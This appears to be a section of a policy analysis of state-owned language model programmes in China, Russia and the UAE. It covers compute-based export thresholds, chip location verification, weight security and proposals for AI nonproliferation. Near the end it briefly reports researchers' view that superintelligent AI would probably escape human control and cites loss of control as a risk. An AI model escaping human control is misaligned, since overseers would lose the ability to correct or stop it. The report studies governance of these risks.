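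No public evidence shows that a large language model from any of these programmes has reached an armed group or a foreign army. The best-documented transfer of AI to a foreign security service involved NTechLab's facial recognition software, which reached companies that supplied Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The most serious allegation concerns flight software that G42 may have given to Huawei, though the software may not have been AI.

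### The 10²⁶ threshold

The withdrawn US rule on model weights and China's draft export list both use a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. The earlier estimate of six operations per active parameter per training token shows how the state models compare. Wang and colleagues reported the token count for TeleChat2, and TII reported Falcon's. The figure for GigaChat 4 is a target that Sber may not have reached.

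| Model | Parameters used for each token | Training tokens | Operations | Share of 10²⁶ | Tokens needed to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeleChat2-115B | 115 billion | 10 trillion | 6.9 × 10²⁴ | 6.9% | 145 trillion |
| GigaChat 4 | 41 billion | 20 trillion (target) | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 4.9% | About 400 trillion |
| Falcon 180B | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 3.8% | 93 trillion |
| TeleChat3, smallest mixture of experts | 4.7 billion | 15 trillion | 4.2 × 10²³ | 0.4% | About 3,500 trillion |
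| DeepSeek-V3 (private, for comparison) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3% | 450 trillion |

None of these models comes close to the threshold. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* called Falcon 180B's training the largest openly documented run of its time, but that run used less than 4% of the threshold. Even if the estimate for TeleChat2-115B were too low by a factor of three, the margin Epoch AI allows for well-documented models, its training compute would be about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

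The formula leaves out later training, such as reinforcement learning, which the US rule would have counted. But to reach the threshold, GigaChat 4's later training would have had to use about nineteen times as much computing as its initial training. China Telecom has not given a token count for Xing4.1-Preview, but this hardly matters because the model, with 17 billion active parameters, would need almost 1,000 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

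The comparison with the US rule is hypothetical for every model in the table because BIS never enforced the rule. TII and China Telecom had also released Falcon 180B and TeleChat2-115B before it existed. The rule could have covered a foreign developer that used chips made with American technology, as TII did. But it applied only to unpublished weights, so publishing would have exempted all of these developers, whatever the size of their models.

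China's draft controls technology that leaves China, so it could apply only to the Chinese models. Its two other tests give different results.

- **Size.** The limit is 2 trillion parameters. China Telecom's largest TeleChat3 model reaches 56% of it and GigaChat 4 would reach 35%. The closest state model is the Beijing Academy's WuDao 2.0, with 1.75 trillion parameters, and that dates from 2021. Nobody would now call it more dangerous than GigaChat 4.
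- **Ranking.** A model in the world's top ten needs a licence. TeleChat2-115B probably would not have qualified, since it trailed DeepSeek's models. Falcon 180B probably would have, if the UAE had had such a law in 2023, because its developers placed it in the top three.

The ranking test would therefore have covered Falcon, which used less than 4% of the threshold amount of computing. But it would not have stopped anyone from getting Falcon, because China's draft grants automatic licences for open releases.

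### Hardware limits on the same training runs

The US rule of November 2026 on rented computing sets a limit of 12 million on the chips' total processing performance, so it would have covered TII's run, which the 10²⁶ test misses. TII rented up to 4,096 A100s. Each has a peak speed of 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a total processing performance of about 5,000 per chip and 20 million for the cluster.

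TII could have rented them freely, because the rule covers customers from Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, and the UAE is not under one. The licence requirement would now apply if a Chinese or Russian company wanted to rent the same cluster in a data centre outside the United States.

The limit would slow such a company more than stop it. About 760 H100s fit under the limit, and at 40% of peak speed they could finish a training run of GigaChat 4's planned size in just over six months and one of TeleChat2-115B's size in nearly nine. Sanctions are a separate obstacle for Sber, which would have trouble finding a willing supplier.

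The rule would not have affected TeleChat2-115B, because China Telecom trained the model on Huawei chips in Shanghai. Of the controls considered here, only restrictions on the chips themselves are relevant to that programme.

### American models below the threshold

BIS set its threshold of 10²⁶ training operations with the best American models in mind. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had used fewer operations than that to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art. Outside estimates of the compute used had typically been too high.

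The disclosure does not cover every model. On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) called the news bad for international agreements that depend on monitoring computing. Vladimir Nesov replied that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, had probably used more than 10²⁶ operations. Nesov's figure for Fable 5, about 3 × 10²⁶, is a guess. If it is right, the withdrawn rule would have covered the two models that worried the Commerce Department in June 2026 but missed most related models.

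Anthropic now wants a lower training-compute threshold for domestic regulation. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company called 10²⁶ FLOPs a starting point when it supported SB 53, California's AI safety law, and has recommended 10²⁵ since June. McCandlish also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research. The lower threshold could bring more of Anthropic's own models under regulation, which makes the proposal more credible than one that would mainly burden competitors.

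Even a training-compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would miss every state model in the table on the central estimates. TeleChat2-115B would reach 69% of that threshold, close enough that the margin of error could put it over, and GigaChat 4 would fall just short even with twice as many training tokens. A threshold of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would include the three largest state models, but also DeepSeek-V3 and many ordinary companies' models, so no compute threshold separates state programmes from everyone else.

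### How better algorithms erode a fixed threshold

A threshold stays the same while developers learn to do more with less computing. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly this happens. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability, then related a model's place on it to training compute:

C = k × ln F + b

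C is capability and F is the number of training operations. The slope, k, measures how much capability rises with more computing when the training recipe stays the same. The remaining term, b, rises when developers find better algorithms or data.

Ho and colleagues estimated k by comparing models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama family, and got an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The exponential of 0.297/0.168 is 5.9, so the computing needed for a given capability fell about sixfold each year.

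At that rate, regulators would have to halve a threshold roughly every four and a half months to keep it at the same level of capability. If they left it at 10²⁶, the computing needed to build a model as capable as one originally trained at the threshold would fall as follows.

| Time since the threshold was set | Fourfold gains a year (Llama 2 estimate) | Sixfold (central estimate) | Twentyfold (Llama 3.1 estimate) |
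|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5.0 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 years | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²³ |
| 3 years | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²² |

BIS issued its rule in January 2025. On the central estimate, by December 2026 a developer using the best current methods could match a January 2025 model trained with 10²⁶ operations by using about 3.3 × 10²⁴. That is two-thirds of what Sber planned for GigaChat 4.

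The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Across the three Llama generations, the plausible range runs from no gain to fiftyfold a year, mostly because k is hard to measure. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the very high Llama 3.1 estimate but had no strong reason to drop it. It is much more certain that there were gains than how fast they came. TII and DeepSeek used similar amounts of computing for Falcon 180B and V3, about fifteen months apart, and V3 is a far stronger model.

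The calculation also assumes the same rate for small and large training runs, but the rate may differ. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help little in small runs and more in large ones. In an invented example, a mixture of experts saves 10% at 10²⁰ operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Sber and China Telecom already work near the upper end of that range, so the caveat matters more for Iran, which might gain less from the same published ideas.

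State programmes also have to learn the new methods before they benefit, as TeleChat2-115B's weak results compared with DeepSeek-V3's suggest. Chinese laboratories shorten the delay by publishing their work, but American companies keep many of their best methods secret, and the gains from those may take much longer to reach programmes in Russia or the United Arab Emirates.

Progress may have sped up since Ho and colleagues collected their data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the independent evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the increase to AI's help with research, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate cannot simply replace the sixfold rate, because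 it concerns what the models could do and the sixfold rate concerns computing.

China's ranking test avoids this problem because it compares models with one another. But if a model in tenth place can help an attacker break into a bank, it can still do so after it falls to thirtieth. A government worried about that attacker would need to keep old models on its list and lower the computing threshold every year.

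### Whether state ownership changes the risk

A state that owns an AI developer can order a transfer that a private company would refuse. It can send engineers to an ally, hand over an unpublished model, or pay for work that no customer wants. A private developer usually has to consider profits, foreign customers and its reputation. On this reasoning, state ownership should make proliferation to armies and allied governments more likely.

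The evidence so far gives this argument little support. In China, where private and state-owned developers work under the same intelligence law, the military notices described earlier name only private models. Private Chinese laboratories make better models than China Telecom does, which is the most likely explanation.

Ownership doesn't predict whether a developer releases its models openly either. The private companies Alibaba and DeepSeek publish their weights, and so do the state-controlled Sber and TII. Sber also released a base model and training checkpoints with *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, as it did with version 4, and few developers of any kind do this.

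Once a model's weights are public, Moscow cannot recall them through its control of Sber, just as Alibaba cannot recall its own. State ownership could matter much more for what developers keep private, such as military data and models fine-tuned on it, and for engineers who can fit a model into a weapon. Outsiders are least likely to see these transfers, so the lack of public cases is only weak evidence that they are rare.

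The comparison is also limited because it covers few programmes, in countries that differ in wealth, alliances and access to chips. China Telecom and DeepSeek are the closest match, but they differ in model quality as well as ownership. If China Telecom's models became as good as DeepSeek's and military buyers still chose DeepSeek, ownership would look unimportant, but if buyers switched to a state supplier, it would look more important than the present evidence suggests.

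An export control based on state ownership would therefore cover the wrong models in China. It would include TeleChat but leave out DeepSeek and Qwen, which the military asks for. The Pentagon's attempt to tie Alibaba to the body that oversees state-owned companies shows how awkward such a test can be. The November rule on rented computing avoids this problem because it is based on where a customer has its headquarters, so it treats Moonshot and China Telecom the same way.

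State ownership can also make a programme easier to influence from outside. Washington could bargain with the UAE's leaders over chips and Huawei equipment together, because the same people controlled G42's strategy and the country's foreign policy. Washington has no similar way to bargain over a model that a private laboratory in Hangzhou has already put online.

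## Proposals for AI nonproliferation and the objections to them

Many proposals to stop dangerous AI capabilities from spreading borrow from the rules on nuclear weapons. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries have promised not to build such weapons, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit their nuclear sites to check. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that apply nuclear lessons to AI. Hatz argues that the comparison can help even where the technologies differ, because it can show which policies worked for uranium but would fail for AI.

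### The conditions behind nuclear nonproliferation

Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have had four advantages. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are scarce and hard to make. Few countries could supply the material or the equipment to produce it. Inspectors have a fair chance of noticing when someone diverts either. And the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb.

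That shared interest took time to develop. In 1946 the American Baruch Plan proposed putting dangerous nuclear work under an international body, but the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to preserve the US lead. Hatz describes research that links the later treaty to the superpowers' ability to destroy each other, which meant both gained from limiting the number of nuclear states. Limiting them also looked urgent. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, the US defence secretary Robert McNamara expected that eight more countries, including Sweden, Australia and Japan, might have nuclear weapons by 1973.

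AI meets these conditions only in part, and the answer depends on whether a government wants to control chips, weights or know-how.

| Condition | Chips | Weights | Know-how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Yes for large training runs, much less for running a finished model | Not after publication | Mostly not, because so much is in papers |
| Few suppliers | Yes, though Huawei offers an alternative | Few for the best models, many for good ones | Thousands of researchers in many countries |
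| Detectable transfers | Partly | Rarely | Rarely |
| Shared interest in denial | Among the US and some allies, but not China | Possibly, against terrorists and criminals | Little, because publication brings prestige and recruits |

Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates production of the best chips and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. But the article calls this concentration temporary and points to large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China.

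Large data centres are hard to hide. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes how inspectors could find them with electricity records or infrared images. Neither would show whether the chips were training a language model or simulating the climate. Software that analyses power use, network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who try to disguise their work. Small shipments of chips are harder to find because chips don't emit radiation that border detectors could pick up.

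Once a developer has published a model's weights, they meet almost none of the conditions. Even the weights of GigaChat 4's flagship version would fit on a portable drive. Know-how is hard to contain even under military secrecy. Hatz cites research on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime atomic bomb programme, which Soviet spies penetrated.

Nuclear technology also has a clear line between civil and military use, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) points out. A country can run power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade, so a supplier can sell it fuel on condition that it does not enrich uranium. No similar condition would work for Qwen, because Airbnb's customer support and a PLA office can run the same weights.

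### "Superintelligence Strategy" and falling costs

One of the clearest plans for AI nonproliferation is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. They want to keep terrorists and other malicious groups from getting models that could help them cause a catastrophe. For rivalry between great powers they propose something else, a form of deterrence in which each side threatens to sabotage the other's most dangerous projects. The nonproliferation plan has three parts:

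- Compute security: governments track advanced chips and keep them from smugglers.
- Information security: developers protect the weights of dangerous models from theft.
- AI security: developers build in safeguards that make a model less likely to help with an attack.

The plan would have a limited effect on the programmes covered here. China Telecom, Sber and the UAE's TII publish their weights, so nobody needs to steal them. Users can also cheaply remove an open-weight model's safeguards. Chip tracking could slow the training of new models, but a group that only wants to run an existing model needs very few chips.

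In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner argues that a deeper problem is how quickly the cost of matching any given level of performance falls, even as the cost of training the best model keeps rising. Toner compares this to a world in which bombs needed less uranium every year. Inspectors would start by watching enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

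Toner therefore thinks chip controls can more realistically limit who can build the most advanced models than keep a given level of dangerous capability from criminals. The same reasoning applies to state programmes. Chip controls might keep Sber behind the best American laboratories for years, but Sber might still eventually match a model that worries officials today.

### Chip controls with location checks

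The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require a way to verify that exported AI chips have not gone to a forbidden destination. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the US Bureau of Industry and Security has so few resources that stopping smuggling has proved almost impossible.

Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the possible ways to track chips as inspections, company statements and signals from the chips themselves. A signal can reveal roughly where a chip is because nothing travels faster than light. Suppose a server in Singapore sends a message to a chip that should be just across the border in Malaysia, and the chip answers using a secret key stored in its hardware. The answer should arrive within a few milliseconds.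 If the chip were in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, the round trip through optical fibre would take at least 45 milliseconds. A smuggler could delay the answer but not speed it up, so to fake the chip's location they would have to extract the key and put it in a device near Singapore.

The US chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account.

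The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 lets the Commerce Department choose the method. Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, sensibly objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the text allows "periodic" audits, and owners who can predict a visit can move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) extended officials' deadline from 180 days to a year.

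In December 2026 the House's annual defence bill included the act and two other measures on chip exports, as AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) reported. Congress had not yet passed the bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that one of the other measures would stop Nvidia from selling its Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

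No foreign government would have to join this scheme, because the requirement applies to the chips. The UAE would probably accept it, since G42 has already agreed to closer monitoring in return for chips. The checks could reveal servers that smugglers had taken to China, Russia or Iran, but they would miss a developer in Beijing who rented chips in Indonesia that were where they were supposed to be. They also would not reliably find the H100s that Sber already has.

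A more ambitious idea is a chip that counts its own operations and stops when its licence runs out. Ansari describes a design whose security circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100, but nobody has built a working prototype. By one estimate, chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop such a system, and it would take another four years to get enough of the new chips into use.

### Protecting weights against theft

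The developer does most of the work of protecting weights. An auditor would have to check who can copy the weights, how well the developer isolates the servers that hold them from the internet, and whether staff would notice a large outgoing transfer. Government specialists could test these defences by trying to break in. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) doubts that companies' security would withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

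All five governments have reasons to guard their own unpublished models, with or without a treaty. A promise not to steal other countries' models would be much less reliable. Hackers linked to North Korea have already attacked software that AI developers use, and no inspector could confirm that a government had ended such operations.

Better security can delay the spread of a leading private model, but only until another developer publishes an equally capable model. Neither the Chinese nor the Russian government has shown any wish to stop such releases.

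### End-use controls and new list entries

SIPRI suggests reforms that would close gaps in existing export controls without a new treaty. States would declare which uses of AI require a licence, such as integration into fully autonomous weapons, and explain when they consider a model "specially designed or modified" or "required". New entries in the Wassenaar or EU control lists could cover sensitive products such as facial recognition, with technical parameters that make it easier to classify the models and training data behind them.

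SIPRI also suggests extending military end-use controls to some high-risk destinations and customers. This could significantly affect sales of unlisted models to the Chinese armed forces, which the common minimum rule does not cover. Sanctions already restrict many similar sales to Russia.

National licensing officials would have to check what the customer really wants the model for. If the supplier installs a private copy, officials could examine the contract and the fine-tuning data, and insist on later visits to the server. But if the customer downloads public weights, there is no application to examine.

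Wassenaar members decide by consensus, so Russia could block a new entry on the control list. The EU could still add it to its own list, but China, the UAE, Iran and North Korea would have no duty to follow either list. Even a well-written entry depends on the exporter's government to enforce it. An entry on facial recognition could have covered the NTechLab software that went to Iran, but Russian officials would have decided whether to license the export.

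Wassenaar members set a precedent for such an entry in 2013, when they added "intrusion software", which hackers use to break into computers, to their control list. Security researchers complained that the wording also restricted their work on fixing flaws, and the members narrowed it in 2017. A carelessly worded entry on AI could similarly restrict people who test models for dangerous abilities.

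US law already has a test that could help avoid this. Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, explains that officials must consider how far other countries have developed a technology, how a control would affect American developers, and whether it would limit the technology's spread. Cremean concludes that many software controls would be ineffective and that any new ones should be narrow. A control on a drone-targeting model trained on an arms maker's private footage might pass the test, but a control on a general language model would be much harder to justify when anyone can download a Chinese equivalent.

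### Agreements among supplier states

Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an agreement on chips modelled on the NPT. An international AI agency would assure suppliers that members were using their chips safely. To do this, it would need to check where members kept their chips and whether their largest training runs followed the agreed rules. Countries that stayed out would lose access to the best chips. The agreement's success would depend on Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, which have key roles in the supply chain.

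The UAE would probably join, because it has accepted similar terms from Washington. China has its own chips and might see the agreement as a way to make the American lead permanent, as Moscow saw the Baruch Plan. Russia, Iran and North Korea already have no legal access to the best chips, so a threat to withhold them would have little force. Suppliers would have to offer those governments chips to bring them in, which is what the sanctions are meant to prevent.

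### Verified limits on research

Limits on chips become less effective as developers find more efficient methods. Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligent AI, therefore asks how governments could verify a ban on some AI research. Scher lists 28 possible measures, from rewards for whistleblowers to automated reviews of companies' code.

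Some of these proposals have been normal practice in other fields for decades. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors permanently at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, though none has ever done so.

Secret data centres are the hardest problem. According to research that Scher cites, developers worked out about half of the new methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100s provide. A Chinese military laboratory asked for sixteen H100s in a single procurement notice. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a serious secret project would eventually need more chips and become easier to find.

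Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people matter to the most advanced research, few enough to monitor. But AI does a growing share of that research, and a hidden project may eventually depend more on chips and a capable model than on people.

An international technical body with staff from the member countries would carry out inspections. None of the five governments seems likely to accept this soon, because inspectors would need access to military laboratories. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003. Scher also warns that governments could misuse the measures for political repression, a particular concern in countries that already censor their researchers.

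### Objections to denial

Controls come too late for models that are already public, but supporters of controls can accept this and still want to delay the next release. Even Toner, who opposes indefinite nonproliferation, values the time before the public can get an equivalent of the best private model. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, however, put that time at a few months at most in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*.

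Controls also give buyers a reason to develop substitutes. AI Frontiers argues that a suppliers' cartel works only if it controls something unavailable elsewhere, and that export controls otherwise only delay buyers. Huawei's gains in China support this, although Beijing wanted self-reliance anyway. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, replies that location checks would let officials approve more exports, so foreign buyers would have less need of Chinese chips. This is a good answer for countries such as Malaysia or Brazil, but not for China, because the controls are meant to deny Chinese buyers the best American chips.

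Restrictions on open release would also harm science and the economy. Singapore built SEA-LION cheaply because Alibaba had published Qwen, and outside researchers can study Sber's training checkpoints. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and policy changes later removed these restrictions, and encryption made online banking possible. But encryption mostly protects the person who uses it, whereas a model that writes hacking tools can be used to harm other people. A narrower policy would delay the release only of models that show such abilities in tests, though testers could miss some.

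Denial can also deepen inequality between states, a common criticism of the nuclear system. The withdrawn US rule on chips and weights, for example, openly favoured 18 partners. Hatz describes a proposal, Chips for Peace, meant to answer this objection. Its members would regulate their own most advanced AI, share the benefits widely, and together restrict supplies to non-members. They would have to share generously to persuade poorer countries, few of which could offer as much in return for chips as the UAE did.

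### Defence and resilience before denial

Some researchers would focus mainly on limiting the harm that widely available AI can do. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues argue that controlling which systems exist and how they spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such control also blocks beneficial uses.

Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". Governments should use it to prepare for what attackers will soon be able to do. In 2026, an American developer warned about the hacking abilities of Zhipu's open-weight model only about three months after the release of Mythos 5. The two models may not be equally capable, but the dates suggest that the buffer for hacking capabilities lasts months rather than years.

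Preparing for cyberattacks would include finding and fixing flaws in the systems of hospitals, schools and power companies, many of which have few security staff. To guard against biological weapons, companies that make DNA to order could screen customers' requests, and governments could improve disease monitoring and stockpile protective equipment. These measures would also help against attacks that don't involve AI.

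Kapoor and Narayanan draw optimism from the history of computer security. Automated tools that anyone could download have long found software flaws on a scale no person could match. Defenders benefited more than attackers because they had better access to their own systems. The International Center for Law and Economics' *You Can't Export-Control the Future* similarly argues that protecting systems in use increasingly matters more than denying adversaries computing power.

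Building resilience is slow and expensive, however, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have done too little to build it. A ministry can restrict one company with an order, but repairing a country's hospital software takes money, legislation and the cooperation of thousands of organisations. Attackers breached South Korean banks in autumn 2026, even though those banks probably had far more to spend on security than most hospitals do.

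*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) rejects a strategy based mainly on defence because some weapons, especially biological ones, appear much easier to make than to defend against. Barnett and Scher want governments to build the ability to halt advanced AI development worldwide, and then to use it. The biological argument is strong, but their case for a halt also depends on their view that superintelligent AI would probably escape human control. Toner agrees that adaptation might fail if AI advances very fast, and does not offer adaptation as an answer to loss of control.

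Rival governments may find it easier to agree on defending against terrorists and criminals than on denying them the technology. American and Chinese experts have met since 2019 in a dialogue run by the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, members of both delegations consider whether their countries could coordinate against misuse of AI by these groups. Each government could warn the other about a software flaw or a new hacking tool without letting inspectors into its laboratories.

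Resilience offers much less protection against a state's own use of AI. Repairing hospital software would not help Iranian protesters whom the police identify by facial recognition, or shorten the range of a missile improved by foreign flight software. Controls on finished products, private data and engineers' help are more useful against transfers like these, provided the exporting government is willing to refuse the sale.
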